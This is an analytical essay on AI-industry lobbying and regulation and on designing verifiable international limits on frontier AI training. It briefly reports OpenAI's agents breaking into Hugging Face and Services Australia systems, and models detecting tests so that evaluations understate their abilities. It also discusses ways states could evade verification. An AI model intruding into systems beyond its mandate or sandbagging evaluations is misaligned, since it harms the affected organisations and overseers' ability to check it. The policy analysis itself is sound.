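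OpenAI took a different approach in an August 2025 letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking the state not to duplicate duties that companies had accepted elsewhere (OpenAI, 2025). The letter mentioned the company's plan to sign the EU code and its commitment to let a federal centre test its models. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critical commentary by nomadsvagabonds, describes the main request as a safe harbor, meaning that a company that follows one set of rules counts as complying with another. That makes sense if both sets cover the same risks. But the federal testing was voluntary, so OpenAI was partly asking California to accept a promise in place of a legal duty.

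Anthropic also gave up little by supporting regulation early. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the company's chief executive, recalls backing the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which make developers disclose their safety procedures. Anthropic had published its own procedures since 2023, so it had less to change than a company that had published nothing.

By the summer of 2026, several companies were asking for stricter rules, provided the rules applied to all of them. The usual reason, which Nolan (2026) gives in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, is that a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less cautious rivals.

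### The $600 billion estimate

The best-known number in the case against differing state laws comes from CCIA. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that the federal government would be about $600 billion better off by the end of 2035 if federal law overrode the states' AI laws. About $561 billion of that is added tax revenue. Wagener reached this figure by assuming that businesses would adopt AI faster without state laws, that faster adoption would make them more productive, and that the extra output would bring in more tax.

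The assumed effect is roughly 1 per cent of the American economy each year. Federal revenue is usually around 17 per cent of national output, so the government would need about $3.3 trillion of extra output to collect another $561 billion. Spread over ten years, that is $330 billion a year. State AI laws might hold back that much output, but most of them are narrow and many are new, so nobody has observed an effect of that size.

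The total saving would fall to about $320 billion if the effect on output were half as large, and to about $39 billion if preemption did not speed up adoption at all. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity and that no independent estimate supports it. The estimated saving to the Treasury also doesn't account for any harm the state laws would have prevented.

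The estimate is even less useful for judging rules for frontier developers. A law like California's SB 53 covers a handful of companies and does not restrict a hospital or a bank that wants to use their models, so repealing it would probably do little to increase adoption.

### From SB 1047 to OpenAI's call for national rules

AI companies' clearest victory was the defeat of SB 1047, California's first attempt to regulate frontier models, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

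OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that rules on frontier safety should come from the federal government, while Meta worried about the effect on openly released models. Anthropic asked for changes. After Wiener made some of them, including dropping a proposed state agency, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said the state should probably pass the bill. More than 100 employees of AI companies also urged Newsom to sign it.

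Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He said it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security. The companies wanted this result, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to it. Nancy Pelosi, a former speaker of the US House, and several other Democrats in Congress had also opposed the bill, and Newsom had his own reasons to protect an industry that pays a lot of tax in his state.

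Wiener then wrote the milder SB 53. According to nomadsvagabonds, a state assembly committee removed the bill's requirement for outside audits in August 2025, though the audits would have started only in 2030, and raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed that version. Lobbying may therefore affect what a law contains more than whether it passes, and changes in committee are much harder to trace than a veto.

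OpenAI's own position has moved a long way since then:

| Date | What OpenAI did | Its position on duties |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Opposed SB 1047 and asked for federal rules instead | Against duties that differ between states |
| August 2025 | Asked California to recognise commitments made elsewhere | For duties it already planned to meet |
| By July 2026 | Endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which requires outside audits | For a new duty in one state |
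| September 2026 | Called for mandatory national rules | For duties on every frontier laboratory |

Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's support for the Illinois legislation surprised even Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar laws and Congress later turns them into a national standard.

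OpenAI asked California to add to the state's safety law in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). On 9 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, including common tests, independent assessment and incident reports. He wanted the rules to apply only to the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier, and wrote that international standards would also be necessary.

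The same post endorsed four California bills. SB 813 and AB 1405 cover independent assessors and auditors, SB 1119 covers chatbots for children, and AB 1864 covers screening orders for synthetic genes. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before, and NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* adds that the company had lobbied against some. All four had already passed the legislature, and Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI gave up very little by endorsing the bills at that stage. As Lehane describes SB 813 and AB 1405, they set standards for assessors and auditors but do not require a frontier developer to hire one.

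### The calls for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, before OpenAI spoke up, more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories were mainly worried that recursive self-improvement would outrun people's ability to understand or control AI systems.

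The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support it, but didn't want a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

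Support was uneven across companies. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories. About three-quarters of them worked at Anthropic (533) or OpenAI (330). Another 191 worked at Google and 62 at Meta. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, though the company was paying for a campaign against state rules.

Amodei's essay of September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier", was more specific. It proposed three steps, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. First, every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic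 governments would try to reach an understanding with China. This last step has four levels, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Amodei thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if companies used them to make their models safer.

Amodei added proposals for legislation on 30 November. They would require developers to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and would let the government block training as well as release. They also include a "speed limit on recursive self-improvement". Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes his post announcing the proposals. In the post, he also said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment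 (making a model behave as its developers intend).

### Money in Washington and in the elections

AI companies are spending much more on lobbying. Nvidia reported $2.15 million for July to September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Anthropic had reported at least $50,000 for the same quarter of 2023. The three figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to the companies' different accounting methods. By the watchdog's count, spending was 61 per cent higher than a year earlier.

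These sums are ordinary for large technology companies. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. The sums also do not show what a company asked for. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a filing lists subjects but not whether the company supported or opposed each provision. Anthropic, which has asked for some of the strictest rules, spent more than OpenAI.

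Election spending was far larger, and the two main networks had opposing goals. The results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published before officials had called two of the races.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of state ones | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Prominent backers | Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and Amodei |
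| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Many of the candidates Leading the Future backed had safe seats and would probably have won without its help, so its record is less impressive than it looks. Its best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in June. It spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so the result isn't evidence that the larger budget wins. The RAISE Act is still law and takes effect in January.

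Campaign spending did not reliably win politicians' agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now the governor-elect of Florida, but he then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Public First helped elect Wiener to Congress. In one exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. A former Biden adviser told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear those voters more than the industry's spending.

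### Do companies block the rules?

Companies are the reason rules fail only if they oppose the rules and their influence changes the outcome. Some companies clearly opposed SB 1047 and the state laws that followed. But by late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking Congress for binding rules, so it is no longer safe to assume that the industry as a whole opposes them.

The companies have influence, and the American system gives more of it to those who want to stop a law than to those who want to pass one. AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future has pointed out, so a network that wants no law has to win over far fewer people than one that wants a strict law.

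It is much harder to show that companies changed the outcome. The strongest example is Newsom's veto of California's SB 1047, though he gave other reasons. But the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state laws, even though large technology companies had wanted the moratorium, and Connecticut ignored the trade group CCIA. In Utah, the known pressure against HB 286 came from the White House. Lobbying probably explains some of the weak provisions in American state laws, but the evidence that it decides whether they pass is mixed.

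### Do large companies want rules that keep rivals out?

Critics argue instead that large companies ask for regulation because it protects them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry usually acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, which is known as regulatory capture. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, made a similar argument about AI on 15 September 2026. He said that companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that people should be "deeply suspicious" when those companies also wanted an exemption from competition law, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (a moat is whatever keeps competitors out) reported similar criticism from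 the administration.

The argument works only if a rule costs small companies proportionately more than large ones, which is plausible. For example, if audits and reports cost every covered developer $25 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 5 per cent of it on them, and one with $50 billion would spend 0.05 per cent.

The argument also depends on the rule applying to those smaller companies, and here it is weaker. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook for the AI age* reports that under Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, a developer has duties only if it trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would have no duties at all. A new company competing with Anthropic at the frontier would soon meet these thresholds, but $25 million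 would add only 2.5 per cent to a research budget of $1 billion, which is a small barrier compared with the price of chips.

A power to block models could give established companies a greater advantage over new ones, because they have staff who know the regulators and can earn money from existing products while officials examine a new one. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also suggests that onerous rules would hurt open models, perhaps the main long-term threat to closed ones. A developer cannot recall a model that anyone can download, so a regulator might reasonably demand more before its release. Lehane says that OpenAI does not want safety rules to restrict open models indirectly, but whether the rules do so will depend on the tests that regulators choose.

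Ferguson's suspicion is strongest on competition law. Leading companies that agree on how fast to improve their products are doing something that cartels do, even if their reason is safety. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Several experts said that existing law lets companies coordinate to prevent catastrophes. Lehane likewise saw no need for a waiver for safety talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Infobae, OpenAI's lobbying report for the same quarter nevertheless lists antitrust protection for sharing information between competitors, although the filing doesn't specify exactly what the company requested.

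A speed limit might not protect the leaders. If it applied only to the most advanced models, other companies could catch up while the leaders waited, though a limit on everyone could keep the current ranking in place. A month earlier, Ferguson himself had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Falling costs give the leaders more reason to want a barrier to entry, but also suggest that they don't have an effective one yet.

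The last premise is about motive, and a company can have more than one. Anthropic may fear its technology and also see that the rules it wants would benefit it. A self-interested proposal can still reduce a real danger, so lawmakers have to judge what the rule would do, whatever the company's motives.

### How to tell sincere support from strategy

A public letter is weak evidence of sincerity because frightened and calculating companies could both sign it, but their detailed requests ought to differ. A company that mainly wants lower costs would ask Congress to override stricter state laws in exchange for accepting federal rules. Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that Amodei describes his proposals as a minimum and opposes broad preemption of state laws. That counts in favor of sincerity, since Anthropic would give up the convenience of a single set of rules.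 The six-week delay also counts in its favor, if Anthropic would not have needed the time anyway.

OpenAI's record is more mixed. In his post of 9 September, Lehane asked lawmakers to require companies to give prompt written notice when their models break into another organization's protected systems. OpenAI could already have given such notice without a law, but it didn't email Services Australia about the Medicare intrusion until 10 September. The Australian government says the company knew about the intrusion in August.

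Executives' donations also matter, though they do not necessarily reflect their companies' positions. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to Leading the Future in 2026. He planned to give another $25 million but backed out after the Bores race, when many OpenAI employees objected. For several months, OpenAI endorsed state safety laws while Brockman helped fund a campaign against their supporters.

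The best evidence of what companies support would be the changes they request in private when lawmakers show them a draft, but federal lobbying reports do not include these requests. The FRONTIER Act may soon offer a more public test, because Trahan's version would allow stricter state laws and add audit requirements. A company that wants binding rules could support that version even if Obernolte does not. AP reported in December that it was still unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

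### What lobbying cannot explain

The events of September 2026 fit neither explanation well. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all expressed support for Amodei's proposal, but both Trump and Beijing rejected it. If the leading laboratories controlled federal policy, Trump would probably have moved towards their position, and if they had captured their regulator, they would probably have received the rules and the exemption that critics say they wanted.

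Other technology donors still supported Trump's side. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 elections, mainly to Republicans. Earlier lobbying may also have had a lasting effect. In March 2025 OpenAI offered to cooperate with the government in return for relief from regulation, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* describes its request to override state laws. Trump issued an order against those laws in December. He may have taken the idea from the companies or already agreed with them, but he kept to it after OpenAI had begun to endorse state laws.

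American lobbying explains even less outside the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious influence over China's leaders. There is also no sign that company money decided how governments voted on AI at the United Nations in November. Those governments would still disagree even if all of California's AI developers asked for a treaty.

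## What an agreement would have to define, check and survive

Even if governments settled those disagreements and all wanted a binding limit on frontier AI, they would still have to define which models it covered, check whether the other parties were complying, and decide on what terms a country could leave. Each choice affects the others. For example, a limit low enough to catch every dangerous model might apply to so many computers that inspectors could never find them all.

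### Which models a rule would cover

Existing laws and proposals identify frontier models by the computation used to train them, their capabilities, or the size of the company. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use a training threshold of 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14409 uses cyber capabilities, and SB 53 also uses revenue to decide which companies have the heaviest duties.

A capability test comes closest to measuring what people fear. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests possible triggers, such as a model that can copy itself without help or carry out cyberattacks at a given level of skill. But governments would have to define these abilities so precisely that no developer could get round the definition, and no one can yet predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before it is trained. For this reason, Scher and colleagues,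 the MIRI team that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, propose limiting computation, although they would rather limit capabilities.

Tests on finished models are unreliable too. Scher, who was first author on the MIRI proposal, points out in a later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. A low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out an ability, and under a treaty every developer would want a low score.

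A revenue test is more useful in a domestic law than in a treaty. Company size is easy to look up, and a domestic law can use revenue to spare start-ups and decide who can afford the paperwork. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A treaty that relied on it would miss military laboratories, which have no revenue but would be a major worry for governments that distrust each other. It could also miss a new company with rich backers, which may spend a billion dollars on chips before it sells anything.

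The practical advantage of computation is that a developer has to plan it before training starts and needs large numbers of expensive, specialised chips for it. But it is only a proxy for danger. By Scher and colleagues' figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. That is a twenty-fifth of the American thresholds and less than half of the EU's, so a treaty that copied either number would not have covered the model.

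Governments could also combine the tests, using a compute threshold to choose which models inspectors examine and then capability tests to decide whether developers may release them. This would suit a rule about release but not a ban on training, because the capability tests would come after the model had been trained.

### How many chips a threshold means

The Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI data centres use, can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 over 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Completing 10^26 operations in that time would therefore take about 29,000 chips.

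The table includes a rough price, based on Scher and colleagues' figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025. Its middle row uses an estimate they cite that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer would need a ninth of the original computation after two years.

| Training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Price of the chips |
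|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 29,000 | $900 million |
| The same capability two years later (about 1.1 × 10^25) | 3,200 | $100 million |
| 10^24 operations | 290 | $9 million |

These inputs are dated, and newer ones would mostly lower the estimates. Training with 8-bit numbers roughly doubles an H100's speed. If training also used half of the chip's capacity, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, 10^26 operations would take about 11,700 chips, and reaching the same capability two years later would take about 1,300. A chip twice as fast would halve those figures.

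The threefold improvement is an average from a 2024 study, so actual progress can be much more sudden. The same study estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

A fixed threshold therefore permits more capable models every year. If the threefold rate continued, in a little over four years a cap of 10^24 would allow models as capable as today's 10^26 ones. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips. They could also restrict the research that makes training more efficient, which is even harder to check.

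### Checking what large data centres do

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how one state could check another's claims about AI. It is a working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, and had not gone through formal peer review. It covers only the use of thousands of advanced chips over several months. That would include the 29,000-chip run in the table and probably the 3,200-chip one, but not the 290-chip one.

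The paper divides the problem into four tasks. An inspecting state has to establish that:

- the operator of a data centre trained and ran its models as it declared;
- those models comply with the rule, for instance by passing a required test;
- the data centre did no other large job on the side;
- the country has no hidden data centres.

A government that wanted to cheat would do so where it was least likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation in each of the first three tasks but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre. A careful cheat would use a hidden data centre, so inspectors would have a 20 per cent chance of catching it, and better inspections at known sites would not improve that chance.

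Some rules need less verification than others. If a treaty required developers to test the models they declare, inspectors could check compliance without searching for hidden data centres. A ban on large training runs is much harder to verify, because each party has to be satisfied that nobody has carried one out anywhere.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle perform all four tasks. The table summarises them.

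| Layer | What it could detect | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code and data that a chip ran | Anything on chips whose security has failed | Needs much research and perhaps new chips |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that does not match the declared job | Jobs that resemble the declared one | Needs research and new equipment |
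| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | Large amounts of undeclared computation | Jobs small enough to fall within the margin of error | Needs research, sensors and separate computers for analysis |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites, false records, banned projects | Projects with a few loyal staff | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other | People who lie well | Could start soon |
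| National intelligence | Hidden sites, chip purchases, secret projects | Small sites; other countries may also doubt the evidence | States already use it in arms control |

Chip features would give the clearest view, because a chip could sign a record of what it had computed. Britain's AI Security Institute has used an early version in a pilot project with Anthropic to run safety tests while keeping data confidential. But researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Hardware flaws often cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion, based on figures from Baker and colleagues.

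Sensors avoid this problem by measuring chips from the outside. Suppose a data centre with 29,000 H100s declares a single job of 6 × 10^25 operations over 100 days, but power meters show that its chips were heavily used throughout. On the earlier assumptions, they could have performed 10^26 operations, which leaves about 4 × 10^25 unexplained. The operator might have cheated or run an inefficient job. To tell which, inspectors would need a good estimate of how much power the declared job should use, and nobody has yet built a reliable way to make one. They could also rerun random segments of the training on their own computers and check whether the results roughly match.

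An inspection regime also has to protect secrets, so that a rival can't use inspections to copy a model's weights. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides guard. The inspecting state would supply and secure the machines, so it could trust the results. The inspected state would control what information left the building, and could limit it to a short answer such as "pass" or "fail".

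Finding hidden data centres would require different methods. Inspectors could follow random samples of new chips from the factory to their destruction. This would be easier because production is concentrated. Scher and colleagues estimate that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with more than 100,000 H100 chips would be hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. The team is unsure about one with 1,000 and expects serious difficulty below 100.

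By that scale, a government would struggle to conceal a 10^26 training run today. If algorithms improved at the average rate, a run that produced an equally capable model would fall into the uncertain range within about two years.

Using several layers of verification makes it more likely that a violation will be detected. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, at least one would succeed 78 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6³). The true figure would be lower because the chances are not fully independent. For example, a small and loyal team would be less likely to produce a whistleblower and more likely to get through interviews.

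For now, an agreement would have to depend mostly on people. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence to give some assurance with little preparation, but they think states could probably get round the technical checks until research makes substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip features that could resist a capable state that feared getting caught. Until then, they would keep inspectors inside data centres. Similarly, the US nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant in the country since 1978.

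### Research that needs few chips

Counting chips is much less effective for controlling research. According to Scher, a study found that researchers had developed around half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

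Developers report, however, that many ideas work well in small tests but fail in large models, and some of the most important innovations only show their full value at scale. A secret project would therefore eventually need a bigger cluster, which would make it easier to notice. Scher proposes that inspectors review the training code on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret team could still make a discovery, but would have trouble using it on any large cluster that inspectors were watching.

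The number of researchers who matter to frontier AI is also limited. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate, and thinks criminal penalties would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. The paper calls this figure speculative. If it were right, and if progress slowed in proportion to effort, a ninefold gain in efficiency would take at least 20 years instead of two. But the researchers who carried on would not be typical, and might include a well-funded government team with some of the best people in the field.

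Scher lists 28 measures that could help. Eight target secret projects, twelve target organisations that have declared themselves, five target the use of known chips, and three target the spread of dangerous models and knowledge. Whistleblower schemes are among the most promising and could start quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI scheme could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families, who might not be safe at home after a government's secret project was exposed.

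Surprise inspections have a less encouraging history. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another party's territory, and the other party cannot refuse, but no party has ever demanded one. The threat of an inspection may still deter cheating, but it is equally possible that governments are reluctant to make a formal accusation.

AI itself could make secret projects harder to detect. As long as human experts do the research, a secret project needs both chips and people, and those people might reveal it. If models could do most of the research, a secret project would need only the chips and a copy of a capable model. For this reason, Scher regards secret data centres as the most difficult challenge.

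Some of the measures would also be dangerous if misused, including monitoring software on researchers' computers, review of papers before publication, and interviews about past work. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A whistleblower channel poses much less of this risk.

### How an agreement would end

Governments that accept a limit on AI will want to know when they can lift it. In a paper for a July 2026 workshop in Seoul, Finke examined how nine earlier agreements dealt with this. None of them sets out conditions for ending the whole treaty once its purpose has been achieved. They mostly specify how a state may leave early.

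In the paper, Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training computation. In this scenario, no party can switch off another's chips, so each complies mainly to protect its reputation. Finke compares conditions for raising the cap, giving most weight to how accurately each one tracks the danger. The grades below are Finke's own judgements.

| Condition for raising the cap or leaving | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Freedom for states | Precedent |
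|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A state's claim of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |

The best measure of danger is progress in preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. But experts disagree on how much progress would be enough. A count of incidents is simpler, but it would cover only the models the agreement allowed, which might behave well even if more powerful ones would not. Somebody who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident deliberately.

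Finke proposes imposing the cap first and setting the conditions for relaxing it later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose those conditions. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This gives governments time to learn, but a party that no longer wanted the cap could refuse both the conditions and the extension. Five years is also a long time to keep a compute threshold fixed. At the threefold annual rate, a given amount of computation at the end of the agreement could achieve what would have taken 243 times as much at the start.

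A party could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. Finke based that period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement had bought enough chips to catch up and was starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when construction began could resume its own work by the time the data centre was finished. The remaining parties would prefer a longer warning. If the departing country already had the chips and trained a model for 100 days after leaving, the others would have a little over seven months between the notice and the finished model.

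The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, had no end date but included the usual right to withdraw over extraordinary events. President George W. Bush used that right in December 2001, giving notice of a US withdrawal that took effect six months later. He said the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states, and also cited how much the world had changed since the Soviet Union collapsed.

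Bush justified the withdrawal by citing dangers from outside the treaty rather than cheating by Russia. A future president could make much the same case for leaving an AI agreement if a country that had never signed it began to catch up. The withdrawal clause also let each party judge for itself whether it had grounds to leave, so Russia could not overrule him. The Senate had approved the treaty in 1972, but Bush withdrew without a new vote. Requiring approval by two-thirds of the Senate would therefore make an AI treaty harder to join but not much harder to leave.

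The ABM Treaty nevertheless lasted for thirty years, far longer than Finke's proposal would. Leaving out an exit clause would not necessarily keep a determined government in a treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally rules out withdrawal from a treaty without such a clause unless the parties meant to allow it or circumstances have changed fundamentally. A government that wanted to leave could claim such a change or stop complying. Finke would omit the clause only if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

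### The MIRI draft agreement

The fullest attempt to write all this into a treaty is the draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. Any country could join. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would run the agreement and could act only if all its members agreed. Under the council, a technical body would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits.

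The limits on training depend on the number of operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Report in advance, use only approved methods, and get consent from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exception |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 | Banned, with the same exception |

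The lowest threshold fits the draft's limit on chips, which would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. A small laboratory could therefore do modest work without supervision, but a banned training run would be impractically slow. Significant research could still escape supervision, because many past innovations needed only half as much computing power as 16 H100s provide. The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research on more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

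Governments would have 120 days to find and register their chips, and would then have to update the register every 90 days. They would monitor new chips from the factory onwards and deny them to countries outside the agreement. A party that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours.

Such an inspection needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which is a serious weakness in the draft because China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft relies partly on each country's intelligence services to make up for this. A refusal would also look suspicious, but suspicion is a poor basis for sanctions and a worse one for force.

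Enforcement would start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a party could take "Protective Actions" against anyone building superintelligence in violation of the limits, including a country that had never joined. These could include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The party would have to explain its action publicly and stop once the threat had gone, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate.

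The terms for leaving are much harsher than those of the ABM Treaty. As under that treaty, a party could withdraw by citing extraordinary events, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. It would still be subject to Protective Actions after it left. These terms address the risk that a country might join, build up its industry and then leave, but they would also make governments much more cautious about joining.

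The paper acknowledges that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. It also concedes that the agreement would give up America's technological lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Taiwan is another difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China claims it as its territory. The paper suggests that Taiwan could declare itself bound without becoming a party, as it does with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

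The draft also assumed, in August 2025, that existing models could not do much to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on the training of new models. That assumption is weaker because developers in both countries have since said that their models speed up research. Inspectors might also have to monitor how people use existing models, which the draft describes as likely to be more invasive and possibly unreliable.

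### Objections to the draft

The most obvious drawback of a halt is losing the benefits that better models would have brought. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models and that the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. But these exceptions would not replace a general model that was better at many kinds of research. Scher and colleagues mainly argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify accepting this loss. Readers who put the chance far lower, or who doubt that a halt would reduce it much, have less reason to accept decades without progress.

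Baker and colleagues doubt that governments could hold back a given capability forever, because chips keep improving and multiplying while algorithms grow more efficient. They propose a less demanding aim, in which verification could let governments understand the newest models early and prepare defences before others acquired the same abilities. Scher and colleagues think that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, would remain much easier to carry out than to stop. They also doubt that defences would work against a superintelligence. The two groups disagree more about whether the world could adapt to what inspectors found than about inspections themselves.

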